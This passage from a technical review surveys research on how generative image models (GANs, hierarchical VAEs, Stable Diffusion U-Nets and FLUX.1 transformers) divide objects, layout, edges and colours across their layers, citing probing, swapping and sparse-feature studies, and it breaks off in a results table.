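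Extra layers made it easier to produce high frequencies, but each extra upsampling step smoothed the picture again. Deeper generators with upsampling between the layers therefore tended to blur detailed photographs. Adding skip connections reduced the blur, probably because they let information bypass some of the upsampling. The preference for coarse structure comes more from fixed upsampling than from the number of layers.

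#### The architecture doesn't supply objects

An untrained generator contains no information about objects or layout. Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior* that as the number of channels grows without limit, the generator's output becomes a stationary Gaussian process, a random texture with the same statistics everywhere. Nothing in such a texture makes a ceiling more likely at the top of the picture, or makes two eyes likely to appear side by side.

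Results from untrained versions of StyleGAN2 are consistent with this. In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) found that pictures from the standard random weights lack fine detail, partly because the noise inputs have no effect before training. They then chose the random weights and noise more carefully. Filters shaped like small waves added fine texture, and using the same filter for all of a layer's output channels added visible lines and edges, but none of these changes produced recognisable objects.

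Even so, the pictures were useful for training. Baradad and colleagues trained a network on the version with lines and edges, then fitted a linear classifier to the network's features. The classifier recognised 58.7 per cent of photographs from 100 categories, compared with 86.1 per cent after training on real photographs and 10.8 per cent with an untrained network. A network can evidently learn much of what helps it recognise photographs from pictures without objects. But the researchers designed the filters and noise by hand, so the result isn't due to the architecture alone.

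Architecture therefore explains why a generator's early layers suit large patterns and its late layers suit small ones. A middle layer's units for sofas must come from training, because architecture doesn't explain them.

### Is it enough to stack layers?

Hierarchical variational autoencoders (VAEs), which have several latent codes instead of one, provide a more direct test of depth. To generate a picture, a hierarchical VAE draws the top code at random, uses it to draw the next code, and continues down to the bottom code, from which it produces the picture. The top code enters at an early layer and the bottom code at a late one. If depth guaranteed the order from large structure to fine detail, the top code would represent objects and the bottom code would represent edges and colours.

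Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017), in *Learning Hierarchical Features from Generative Models*, proved that training doesn't require any such division. Call the picture x and the codes z₁ to z_L, with z₁ at the bottom. The encoder gives q(z|x), the probability of the codes for a given picture, and the generator has its own distribution p over codes and pictures. Training maximises a quantity called the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which on average over the training pictures equals

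ELBO = −H(p_data) − KL(p_data(x) ‖ p(x)) − E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))]

Here p_data is the distribution of real pictures and H is its entropy, which training can't change. KL measures the difference between two distributions. It is never negative, and it is zero only if they are identical. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The ELBO is highest when both KL terms are zero. The generator then produces pictures exactly as often as they occur in the data, and the encoder gives exactly the codes from which the generator would have made each picture.
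2. Encoder and generator therefore agree on how pictures and bottom codes go together. In particular, p(x|z₁) gives the right probability of each real picture for a given bottom code.
3. Take any picture, use the encoder to draw a bottom code for it, and use the generator to draw a new picture from that code. Repeat this many times.
4. This procedure is a Gibbs chain, a standard way of sampling from a distribution by drawing one part at a time. If the chain can get from any picture to any other, its pictures eventually follow the distribution of the data.
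5. The chain never uses the codes above z₁, so the bottom code alone is enough to regenerate the data.

To test this, Zhao and colleagues trained a VAE with three codes on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The chain used only the bottom code, but its digits looked about as good as those from the whole model.

The theorem shows that a model can get a perfect score even if its bottom code contains everything, so a high score is no evidence of a useful hierarchy. This doesn't mean that the upper codes are empty, because the model still needs them to choose a sensible bottom code when it generates a picture in one pass. The condition in step 4 also matters, because if the bottom code recorded every pixel exactly, the chain would return the same picture forever.

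The result also applies most directly to a simple chain of codes. Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* that the picture in such a chain depends directly only on the bottom code. They used a design in which it depends on all the codes. For designs like this, Zhao and colleagues proved a weaker result, in which the Gibbs chain uses all the codes but still doesn't need the generator's rules for drawing one code from another.

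#### The top code held nearly all the variation

A second experiment tested what each code contributes. Zhao and colleagues trained VAEs with three codes on MNIST and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Each code below the top one is a prediction from the code above it plus some random noise:

z_ℓ = μ(z_{ℓ+1}) + σ(z_{ℓ+1}) · ε_ℓ

The function μ gives the prediction, σ sets the amount of noise, and ε_ℓ is the noise. The researchers varied the noise at one level while holding it fixed at the other two. They found no notable hierarchy of features. Varying the top level changed almost everything about the digits, while varying either lower level made only minor local changes.

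This is consistent with the theorem, in which the bottom code is sufficient on its own, because the bottom code inherits its content from the codes above. It can contain everything needed to draw the digit even if its own noise adds almost nothing new.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a stack has trouble learning a hierarchy because each code follows a Gaussian distribution around its prediction. A Gaussian has a single peak, so it can't represent the parts of an object well when they come in several distinct forms, as they often do. A chair may have four legs or one central post, for instance, and the average of the two isn't a sensible chair. The objection is weaker for very deep models, because many Gaussian steps in a row can produce a complicated distribution.

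#### A hierarchy from unequal depth

Zhao and colleagues then designed a different model, the variational ladder autoencoder. Its codes are independent, so none predicts the next. The top code passes through the most layers of computation on its way to the picture, while the bottom code joins near the end and passes through only a few. The encoder has the same arrangement in reverse. The idea is that abstract features, such as the identity of a digit, need more computation than simple ones, such as colour, so training should put each feature in the code with a suitable amount.

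The researchers varied one code at a time and described what changed:

| Code | MNIST digits | House numbers | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top (most layers) | Mostly which digit it is | General structure | Pose and general structure |
| Upper middle | No such code | Which digit it is | Identity |
| Lower middle | Width and tilt | Shape of the same digit | Skin and hair colour |
| Bottom (fewest layers) | Stroke width | Colour scheme | Colour of the surroundings |

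(The MNIST model had only three codes.)

For faces, this is much the same order as in StyleGAN, from pose through identity to colour. Each of the ladder's codes is a vector for the whole picture, so the order can't come from codes that each cover a different area. It more likely comes from the codes' different routes to the pixels. StyleGAN's styles also enter at different depths. However, the evidence for the ladder consists of sample pictures, and Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how often each code changed the wrong feature.

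### Later, much deeper VAEs

Zhao and colleagues' stacks had only three codes. Child (2020) trained hierarchical VAEs with up to 78 layers of latent codes in *Very Deep VAEs Generalize Autoregressive Models and Can Outperform Them on Images*. The codes are grids that increase in size from a single cell, and Child found a clear order from large structure to fine detail.

Child encoded photographs of faces into latent variables, kept those up to a certain resolution, and had the model sample the rest. The first few low-resolution layers almost completely determined the global features of the face, although they held less than 1 per cent of the latent variables. The high-resolution variables filled in local details, and seemed to do so independently at each location.

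Depth did improve the model. Child compared networks with the same 41 million parameters and found that the test loss fell from 4.30 with three successive latent layers to 3.95 with 48. However, this loss measures how well the model fits the pictures, not how well it separates their features. Moving some of the 48 layers from the smallest grids to the largest also reduced the loss slightly, from 3.98 to 3.95. Child suggests that local details and textures account for more of the information in a picture than global features do.

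These models don't refute Zhao and colleagues' claim, because they have codes on grids of different sizes as well as greater depth. Even with both, the order from large structure to fine detail isn't automatic. When Child used learned upsampling, the network sometimes didn't use the codes on the smallest grids. This didn't happen when upsampling simply copied values. Liu and colleagues' untrained generators also depended on fixed upsampling, though possibly for a different reason.

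Vafaii (2023), in *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function with Generative Modeling*, trained VAEs on simulated patterns of visual motion rather than ordinary pictures, and found a benefit of hierarchy there too. A linear probe could read the causes of the motion, such as a moving object or observer, more easily from a hierarchical VAE. Samples from a VAE with a single code left out the objects entirely.

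#### What the upper and lower codes carry

Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, tested how specific each level is to the training pictures. They trained a hierarchical VAE on small pictures of clothing, then gave it handwritten digits, which were not in the training data. Using all its codes, the model reproduced the digits surprisingly well. The researchers then kept only the upper codes from the encoder and had the model generate the lower ones. The more of the lower codes they replaced, the more the results looked like clothing. Evidently, the lower codes can describe strokes and edges in almost any picture, while the upper codes are specific to the kind of picture in the training data.

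A comparison of two encoders also supports this. Havtorn and colleagues trained one VAE on clothing and another on digits, then gave both the same pictures. Features in the early layers, nearest the pixels, were strongly correlated between the two models, but the correlation fell in later layers.

Their experiment with faces complicates this division. They encoded a photograph of a person in sunglasses and again replaced more and more of the lower codes. The sunglasses first turned into ordinary glasses and then disappeared. In another picture, a man with long hair became a woman with long hair. Sunglasses are objects, yet the lower codes held the information that distinguished them from ordinary glasses. Havtorn and colleagues explain that without those codes, the model defaults to what is most common in its training pictures. The lower codes in a hierarchical VAE can therefore carry information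 about unusual objects as well as edges and colours.

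## Where do diffusion U-Nets hold objects, edges and colours?

In Stable Diffusion's U-Nets, objects and layout depend mostly on layers with coarse grids, near the middle of the network. Colours and textures depend more on layers with fine grids and on the later part of the decoder. There is little evidence on edges, because researchers have rarely tested them separately from other fine detail. The exact layers also differ between models, so a result from one U-Net may not hold for another.

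### From the noisy code to the predicted noise

The U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes in a noisy VAE code on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Its first half, the encoder, shrinks the grid to 32, 16 and finally 8 cells across. The bottleneck works on the 8 by 8 grid, and the second half, the decoder, enlarges the grid back to 64 by 64. (This encoder and decoder are parts of the U-Net, separate from those of the VAE.)

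According to *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections* (Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025), the encoder has four blocks with three parts each. Each part has a skip connection that copies its feature maps to the matching part of the decoder, for 12 connections in all. The decoder stacks these copies with the maps coming up from the bottleneck, so its next convolution can combine the two.

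The skip connections matter because the network has to predict the noise in each of the code's 4,096 cells. The noise in each cell is independent of the noise in the next, so the output is full of fine detail. Without skip connections, each bottleneck cell would have to carry the noise for an 8 by 8 patch of the code. The bottleneck has room for this, since its 1,280 channels hold 81,920 numbers, five times as many as the code, but copying the detail straight across is much easier to learn.

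A U-Net therefore has two places for fine detail, the start of the encoder and the end of the decoder. Dividing its layers into inner ones, which have coarse grids, and outer ones, which have fine grids, is more useful than dividing them into early and late. An inner layer of the encoder may still do something different from an inner layer of the decoder.

### Editing pictures at the bottleneck

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) looked for meaningful features in the bottleneck. They called its activations "h-space" and edited pictures by adding a direction Δh to them. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) sets out their method. Leaving out any fresh random noise, each edited denoising step is

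xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · P(xₜ | hₜ + Δhₜ) + D(xₜ | hₜ)

Here hₜ is the bottleneck's activation at step t, P is the network's current estimate of the finished picture, and D puts some of the noise back for the next step. The edit changes only P. Kwon and colleagues reported that one direction had much the same effect on different pictures, that the size of the change was proportional to the size of the shift, and that directions stayed consistent across denoising steps.

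*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) shows an example in which adding a direction puts a smile on a face. Editing P alone strengthened the effect but wasn't essential. The paper concludes that the bottleneck determines most of a picture's high-level content but doesn't completely specify the picture, as one would expect in a network with skip connections.

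This result doesn't transfer well to Stable Diffusion. Schaerf and colleagues generated two pictures, saved activations from one, and inserted them into the other at every denoising step. Doing this with the bottleneck's activations made almost no visible difference. They point out that most of the earlier work used models that took no text prompts and were trained on narrow collections such as celebrity faces. In Stable Diffusion the prompt enters at many layers, so the decoder can probably get information about the object without the bottleneck.

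The bottleneck of such models still contains readable information about artistic style as well as objects. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that pictures by different artists form separate clusters there at all four noise levels tested. These clusters show that style is present in the activations, but not that the bottleneck controls it. *SCALEX* (2025) describes the bottleneck's activations as meaningful but noisy and highly dependent on the denoising step.

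### Objects on the 16 by 16 grid

Schaerf and colleagues got much larger effects from the skip connections, which they swapped in groups of three:

| Skip connections swapped | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|
| Nearest the bottleneck | Little change |
| Next group out (16 by 16 grid) | Layout and shapes follow the other picture |
| Third group out | Random distortions |
| Outermost | Much like blending the pixels of the two pictures |

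In one example, putting the 16 by 16 connections from a picture of an elephant into a picture of a zebra produced an image with the elephant's outline and savannah background, but the zebra's stripes and colours. So these connections carried the shapes, while the colours and stripes came through the rest of the network.

Two of the three connections in this group accounted for most of the transfer. One of them alone transferred only the shape of the foreground object, and adding the other transferred the layout of the whole picture. Schaerf and colleagues plotted the 1,280 channels of one connection and found that over 90 per cent showed the same shape, either at different strengths or inverted. Because so many channels repeat the same shape, ablating a single one would probably change very little.

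The outermost swap is this experiment's closest test of edges. If it acts like blending pixels, the outermost connections must carry fine local detail from the start of the encoder to the end of the decoder. That detail would include edges, but the test can't separate them from colours or noise. The results are also only example pictures, with no count of how often each swap had its effect.

#### Distances between objects

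Using a different method, Bonechi, Andreini and colleagues (*Diff-Props*, 2024) also singled out the encoder's 16 by 16 layers. They passed 1,000 photographs from each of two collections, Pascal VOC and COCO, through Stable Diffusion at the last denoising step. For every object, they averaged a layer's activations over the object's mask and measured how far apart the averages were.

If a layer groups things by what they are, two dogs in different photographs should be closer together than a dog and a sofa in the same photograph. If it groups them by lighting, colour or setting, the dog and the sofa could be closer. These are the average distances on COCO:

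| Layers | Same class, same photograph | Same class, different photographs | Different classes, same photograph | Different classes, different photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 by 64 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| All 32 by 32 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Decoder, 16 by 16 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Encoder, 16 by 16, first layer | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Encoder, 16 by 16, second layer | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

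Only the first 16 by 16 encoder layer clearly passes the test, with 0.67 for the two dogs against 0.75 for the dog and the sofa. In the second layer, the difference between 0.78 and 0.79 is not statistically significant. The setting of the photograph matters more than the class of the object in the finer layers and in the decoder.

The advantage of that one layer is modest. The distances vary by 0.12 to 0.15 around their averages, more than the gap of 0.08, so many individual pairs would be ordered wrongly. The test was also easier on Pascal VOC, where the 32 by 32 layers and the decoder's 16 by 16 layers passed too. Bonechi and colleagues left out the bottleneck, so they can't say whether it would have done better.

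### What the decoder adds

Tests suggest that the decoder represents rough shapes first, then parts of objects, then textures and colours. In *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Features for Text-Driven Image-to-Image Translation*, Tumanyan, Geyer and colleagues (2022) collected 20 real and generated pictures of human-like figures. They took the decoder's activations about halfway through denoising, used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations varied most, and displayed the top three as colours.

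The decoder's first layers showed little more than a blob where the figure stood. In layer 4, matching body parts such as legs, torsos and heads had the same colours in every picture, even when the figures looked very different. Later layers showed increasingly fine detail, ending in the predicted noise.

Tumanyan and colleagues then intervened by copying decoder activations from a guide picture into a new picture with a different prompt. Copying layer 4 alone didn't preserve the guide's structure well enough. Copying layers 4 to 11 did, but the new picture also picked up the red of a T-shirt and the blue of a pair of jeans. This is causal evidence that the later layers carry colour and some of the precise shape.

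They solved this by copying the activations only at layer 4 and just the self-attention from the later layers. Self-attention determines how strongly each location draws on every other location, so copying it can preserve which regions belong together without copying their colours. Copying the self-attention alone gave a misaligned structure.

#### Pet breeds and textures in *Revelio*

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) object that the claim about layers in *Plug-and-Play* is based on only 20 pictures of human-like figures and may not extend to other subjects or models. This criticism is fair for the principal components, but less so for the copying experiment. Kim and colleagues also say the earlier paper found fine detail in early layers, but Tumanyan and colleagues found it in the later layers of the decoder.

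Kim and colleagues passed several collections of photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt. They studied the bottleneck and the first three decoder blocks, and left out the encoder because its information reaches the decoder through the skip connections. For each block, they averaged the activations over all locations, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages with 32 features active at a time.

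In the bottleneck, features grouped photographs of cats and dogs by arrangement, such as animals on a blanket or dogs in profile. The second decoder block had features for single breeds, such as Persian cats and Newfoundland dogs. The third block had features for grass and for black-and-white colouring.

To put numbers on this, Kim and colleagues took the ten pictures that most activated each feature and calculated the standard deviation of their class numbers. A low score is meant to show that a feature responds to a single class:

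| Block | Pets | Caltech-101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 9.48 | 9.35 | 25.35 |
| First decoder block | 9.90 | 15.65 | 29.10 |
| Second decoder block | 8.59 | 21.33 | 34.30 |
| Third decoder block | 9.67 | 25.61 | 36.38 |

On Caltech-101 and ImageNet, which contain broader categories such as ships and elephants, the bottleneck has the purest features. Kim and colleagues suggest that rough shape is enough to tell a ship from an elephant, but that telling two breeds apart needs detail that appears only in the second decoder block.

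The score has a serious weakness because it depends on class numbers, which are arbitrary. A feature that responds equally to breeds 1 and 2 scores 0.5, while an equally mixed feature that responds to breeds 1 and 37 scores 18. For 37 equally common breeds, ten pictures chosen at random would score about 10. All four pet scores are close to that, so they are weak evidence of any difference between the blocks.

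The classification tests are more convincing. Kim and colleagues trained a small convolutional classifier on each block's activations to name the breed:

| Model | Bottleneck | Second decoder block |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 69.97% | 88.61% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 56.80% | 84.74% |
| DeepFloyd-IF | 61.16% | 84.08% |

The DeepFloyd-IF U-Net works on pixels instead of a VAE code, so the U-Net decoder's advantage doesn't come from the VAE. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy fell sharply from the third decoder block onwards. The gap between the bottleneck and the second decoder block was much smaller on Caltech-101, which fits the idea that broad categories need less detail. But the second decoder block also has a finer grid than the bottleneck, which a convolutional classifier can use.

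Breeds were easiest to recognise in nearly clean pictures, while the sparse features for Caltech's categories were purest with somewhat more noise. *Revelio* also includes a diffusion transformer, DiT, whose block 14 gave the same 88.61 per cent as the best U-Net block. DiT's sparse features were purest in the middle blocks, but unlike the U-Net's bottleneck, they didn't group pictures by pose or arrangement.

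Both studies therefore find object parts or types earlier in the decoder than fine texture, even though they used very different pictures. Neither tested edges separately.

### A different prompt for each layer

Each of Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers can take a different prompt. *P+* (Voynov, Chu and colleagues, 2023) divides these layers into an inner group with coarse grids and an outer group with fine ones. When the inner layers received "green lizard" and the outer layers received "red cube", the model drew a red lizard. With the prompts swapped, it drew a green cube.

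They then tested this on a larger scale. The U-Net has 16 cross-attention layers, one on the 8 by 8 grid and five on each of the three finer grids. Voynov and colleagues used 64 pairs of prompts in the form "blue car, impressionism" and "red house, graffiti":

1. Give every layer the first prompt.
2. Switch the innermost layer to the second prompt, then widen the switched group outwards in stages until it includes every layer.
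3. Generate eight pictures for each pair at each stage.
4. Use CLIP to score how well each picture matches the object, colour and style in each prompt.

The object changed from a car to a house once the inner layers received the new prompt. The colour changed only near the end, after the outer layers received it too. Style fell between the two, and every layer contributed to it, probably because a style such as impressionism affects both shapes and textures.

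A simpler measurement gave a consistent result. Across 2,000 prompts that combined an object with a style or texture word, the 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 layers gave relatively more attention to the object word, while the finer layers gave relatively more to the style or texture word.

These experiments show where each word of the prompt takes effect, which isn't quite the same as where the network encodes the resulting object. A lizard's shape, for example, may originate in the inner layers and still be present in the outer ones. The widening groups also mix encoder and decoder layers of the same grid size, so the experiments can't show which half of the network determines the colour.

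### Four blocks of SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo is a faster version of the larger model Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and needs only one to four denoising steps. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to compare blocks within its U-Net. They began by ablating each of the 11 transformer blocks that receive the prompt and looking at what happened to five pictures. Four blocks had the largest effects:

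- **down.2.1**, near the end of the encoder. Without it, the sizes, directions and framing of objects changed.
- **mid.0**, in the bottleneck. The effect was subtle and hard to describe.
- **up.0.0**, at the start of the decoder. Local details disappeared, but the composition mostly stayed the same.
- **up.0.1**, the next block in the decoder. Most of the colours and textures disappeared.

For each of these blocks, the researchers recorded what the block added to its input while the model generated images for 1.5 million captions. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these additions, using a dictionary of 5,120 features in the main version.

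They tested the effects of single features in two ways. They strengthened or weakened a feature in a picture where it was already active. In a picture of a sloth professor at a barbecue, weakening features in down.2.1 removed strings of lights, tents and people from the background. They also gave the model an empty prompt and activated one feature alone. Features from down.2.1 often produced a related object, while those from up.0.1 filled the picture with texture.

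The researchers also asked GPT-4o to describe the features in down.2.1, the composition block, from the pictures that activated them. Most of the 20 published descriptions name objects or scenes, such as sneakers, glasses or spectator seating, but others name materials, such as wooden surfaces and yarn.

#### Measuring the roles

Three measurements cover all four blocks:

| Block | Texture score | Colour spread | Change inside the active area | Change outside it |
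|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.16 | 86.2 | 148 | 116 |
| mid.0 | 0.14 | 84.7 | 69 | 32 |
| up.0.0 | 0.18 | 86.3 | 105 | 38 |
| up.0.1 | 0.20 | 73.8 | 125 | 27 |

The texture score is the CLIP similarity between the word "texture" and the pictures that features produce on an empty prompt. Photographs of real textures score 0.18 and random pictures score 0.13. The colour spread measures how much the colours vary where a feature is active, so a low value means the feature is active on a narrower range of colours. Block up.0.1 has the highest texture score and the lowest colour spread, which supports its role. But the texture score is weaker evidence than it looks, because up.0.0 also scores as high as real textures, and its texture-like pictures had no visible connection to the pictures that normally activate its features.

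The last two columns show how much the pixels changed when the researchers strongly weakened a feature. For up.0.1, the change was more than four times as large inside the feature's active area as outside. For down.2.1 it was only about 1.3 times as large, as one would expect from features that affect the whole composition. (The paper's table labels these two columns the other way round, but its text describes the larger changes as the ones inside.)

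#### Moving features between pictures

Surkov and colleagues also built a benchmark from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a bunny in one and a pig in the other. They generated both pictures from the same noise and marked the two animals with a segmenter. They then found the features that differed most between the pictures and transferred them from one to the other. The benchmark covers nine kinds of edit, with 20 to 47 pairs for each. Sparse features worked better than single neurons for every kind except deleting an object, where the object often moved elsewhere.

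The researchers then counted how many of the moved features came from each block. Most came from up.0.1 for changes of colour, material, background and style, and from up.0.0 for changes to objects and poses. Few came from down.2.1, which surprised the researchers because that block had strong effects in the other tests.

One possible reason is that both pictures in a pair start from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, so their compositions hardly differ. The counts also show only where activity differed between the two pictures. The researchers moved features from all four blocks together, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much each block changed the result.

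All four blocks work on a 16 by 16 grid, so grid size can't explain why up.0.1 affects colour and texture while down.2.1 affects composition. In SDXL Turbo, a block's position along the path seems to matter more than grid size, although in Stable Diffusion 1.4 the colour words had most of their effect on finer grids. The study covers only blocks that receive the prompt, so it doesn't show what the outermost convolutional layers do with edges.

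### The order differs between U-Nets

*The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (Schaerf, 2025) describes a wider version of the swapping experiment, which inserts one picture's activations into another at every layer of several diffusion models. Almost all of the models had some layers for structure, some for content, and some for colours and surface detail, but the positions of these layers differed greatly between models.

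In Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, the most important layers were late in the encoder. In SDXL they were in the bottleneck and the early decoder, and in Kandinsky they were all in the decoder. The content layers came before the surface layers in most models, but in Stable Diffusion 1.4 the order was reversed. The SDXL result fits poorly with the weak effect of mid.0 in SDXL Turbo, perhaps because replacing a layer's whole output is a much larger change than removing what one block adds to it.

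This is good reason not to assume that a layer has the same role in different U-Nets. It also weakens any explanation based only on the U-Net's shape, since these models share that shape.

### How much comes from the text encoder

Some information about objects is already in the prompt before the U-Net runs. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to turn the prompt into vectors, and Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025) argue in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* that most of the model's semantic information about objects comes from this encoder.

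One study used 1,000 nouns that people had rated from 1 to 5 on 229 attributes, such as whether the thing is dangerous or made of metal. It gave Stable Diffusion each noun as a prompt, generated 50 pictures, and trained linear probes to predict the ratings from three places: the text encoder, the U-Net's bottleneck and the U-Net's output. The average error was lowest at the text encoder's last layer, higher at the bottleneck and highest at the output. Even so, 99.74 per cent of the probes on the final output did better than chance.

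The probes also mixed up attributes more at later stages of the model. Pairs of attributes that are unrelated in people's ratings but had similar probe weights made up 3.7 per cent of all pairs in the text encoder, 10.1 per cent in the bottleneck and 20.2 per cent in the output. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that the diffusion process works mainly as a visual decoder for the information CLIP supplies.

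However, the comparison favours the text encoder. People rated the word "bear", not particular pictures of bears. The text encoder also gives the same vectors for "bear" every time, while the U-Net's activations change with the random noise. A linear probe may be worse at detecting a bear that appears in a different place in each picture. Attributes of physical appearance were harder to predict than others at all three places, so the ratings may suit text better than pictures.

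*Revelio* provides evidence that the U-Net can represent objects without help from the prompt. Kim and colleagues used an empty prompt, so the information about breeds had to come from the photographs. In one comparison, adding a prompt inferred by CLIP raised accuracy on pets only from 88.69 to 90.97 per cent and left accuracy on types of aircraft at about 65 per cent. The U-Net may still have learned these distinctions partly from the captions used in its training.

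## Do diffusion transformers follow the same order?

Diffusion transformers don't follow the GAN order, in which objects come before colours. In the first third of FLUX.1, features for edges and colours come first, then those for objects, then those for layout. Probes of other transformers suggest that object information becomes easier to read with depth, then harder again near the output. Yet removing or changing whole early blocks strongly affects which object appears. Both results can hold because an early block can help determine the object before any feature is active on the object's shape.

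### One grid size throughout

In a GAN, large structure comes first mainly because the first grids are too coarse for fine detail. But a diffusion transformer keeps the same grid throughout, so in FLUX.1 each patch covers 16 by 16 pixels in all 57 blocks. Attention also gives the first block access to the whole picture.

The grid therefore doesn't determine whether objects come before or after edges. But the task requires both ends of the network to handle fine detail, as in a U-Net, so objects are most likely to be encoded in the middle.

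The first 19 blocks of FLUX.1, numbered 0 to 18, are double-stream blocks, which keep the picture's patches and the prompt's words in separate streams that exchange information only through attention. The other 38 are single-stream blocks, which process both together. Every block adds its results to a running total called the residual stream, so removing a block takes away only its own contribution and leaves those of earlier blocks in place.

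### Tracing a feature to earlier ones

The most detailed evidence on FLUX.1 comes from *DifFRACT*. Mazur and colleagues used FLUX.1[schnell], a version that needs only four denoising steps, and trained one transcoder per stream for each of blocks 0 to 15. They also trained transcoders for block 18. Each transcoder approximates an MLP in two steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc),  MLP(x) ≈ W_dec · z + b_dec

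Here x is the MLP's input at one patch or word, after an adjustment for the denoising step. The list z holds the activations of 49,152 features, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. A penalty during training keeps almost all activations at zero, so the image-stream transcoders use between 82 and 605 features per patch on average. Each column of W_dec is the direction one feature adds to the MLP's output.

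To find out why a particular feature is active, the researchers trace it backwards:

1. Run the model on a prompt and save its activations at one denoising step, including how strongly each position attends to every other.
2. Hold the attention strengths and the scale of each normalisation at their saved values. Replace each MLP with its transcoder, plus a saved correction for the transcoder's error. The output for this prompt stays the same, but each feature's input is now a weighted sum of earlier features.
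3. Choose a target feature at one patch and calculate how much each earlier feature contributed to its input.
4. Repeat the calculation for the most influential of those earlier features, up to 1,000 times. Then merge the copies of each feature at different positions and discard the weak connections.

The result is an attribution graph. Each contribution is

A = z · w

where z is the earlier feature's activation and w measures how strongly the direction it adds drives the target. As an invented example, suppose that a feature for cat eyes has an input of 1.8. An earlier feature for eyes has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2.0. A feature for dogs with an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.2 contributes −0.6. The remaining 0.4 comes from the prompt and from whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. Before the researchers discard anything, the contributions add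 up exactly to the target's input, apart from a constant.

For targets in the image stream, the features account for only 46 per cent of the total, errors for 30 per cent and the network's initial inputs for 12 per cent. Mazur and colleagues also ablated single features in the original model and compared the effects with those the graphs predicted. The rank correlation averaged 0.68 for image-stream targets, which is decent evidence that the graphs describe the original model. But because the attention strengths are fixed, the graphs can't show why the model attended to one place instead of another.

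### Edges at block 6, objects at block 12

To see what the features respond to, the researchers ran 100,000 prompts and looked at the pictures and words that most activated selected features in three blocks:

| Block | Image stream | Text stream |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Vertical edges, diagonal lines, thin cables, grids, red regions, white regions | Phrases such as "crochet teddy bear", actions such as taking a photograph |
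| 12 | Bicycles, cat eyes, noses, hands gripping things, reflections, shadows | Personal names, quantities |
| 18 | The floor or table under a scene, the right-hand outline of the main object, tiled bathrooms, city views | Mostly a marker for the end of the prompt |

The order of features in the image stream is nearly the reverse of that in a GAN, where units for objects come before units for materials and colours. It looks more like the order in a classifier. Unusually, block 12 also has features for reflections and shadows. One responds to mirror images in water or glass, whatever object is reflected, another to the boundary between light and shadow, and a third to whole cast shadows. Mazur and colleagues take these features as a sign that the model represents the geometry of the scene by this block.

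Features in the text stream lose their connection to particular words as features in the image stream come to represent objects and scenes. The researchers suggest that the image stream has already taken up most of the prompt's content by block 18.

The evidence for this order comes from selected examples. The researchers displayed 256 of each transcoder's 49,152 features, or about 0.5 per cent. Their selection score favoured features that had unusually strong peaks and were often among the most active. They describe block 12 as the richest in recognisable objects but don't count the features of each kind, so the mix among the rest could be different.

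Colour features also continue after block 6. The same study found a feature for red regions at block 10 and one for watercolour style at block 11. The outline feature at block 18 is a very selective kind of edge feature. Low-level features may therefore persist as more abstract ones appear.

The method may also miss features that matter mainly for fine texture, because the transcoders reproduce some fine detail poorly. When Mazur and colleagues replaced all 32 MLPs in blocks 0 to 15 with transcoders, the pictures kept their composition and object positions but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

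The study's biggest gap is that its transcoders stop at block 18, only a third of the way through FLUX.1. Up to that point, the study shows a sequence from edges to layout, but the 38 single-stream blocks that follow could contain low-level features again.

#### Removing a reflection

Interventions confirm that some of these features affect the picture. Mazur and colleagues found reflection features in blocks 11 and 12, and the block 11 feature was by far the largest contributor to the block 12 feature. They suppressed each feature in 85 pictures, and one annotator judged the results without knowing which feature they had suppressed.

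Suppressing the block 11 feature removed or weakened the reflection in 44 pictures, and the water or mirror stayed intact in 38 of those. Suppressing the block 12 feature removed or weakened it in 48, but the water or mirror stayed intact in only 18 of those. Suppressing two weakly connected features from block 11 at the same strength left all 85 pictures unchanged. This is good evidence that the reflection features have a specific effect, and that features for the same thing in neighbouring blocks can differ in how much else they change. The ten experiments with blind ratings didn't test the edge features from block 6.

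### Why one colour feature isn't enough

FLUX.1 often draws a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. To find out why, Mazur and colleagues traced what affects the red feature at block 10. Some features in the text stream respond to words for things that are usually red, such as "stop sign", and increase the red feature's activation. Features for the requested colour reduce it, but often not enough.

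The researchers then tried to correct the colour by suppressing the red feature, either alone or together with three companions from the text stream of blocks 0 to 7. They chose the companions from the attribution graph or, for comparison, picked the three features that were most often active together with the red one. They used eight prompts with 30 random starts each and repeated the test on two other models. These are the shares of pictures that took the requested colour:

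| Features suppressed | FLUX.1[schnell] | FLUX.1[dev] | SD3.5-medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red feature alone | 21.6% | 19.3% | 22.2% |
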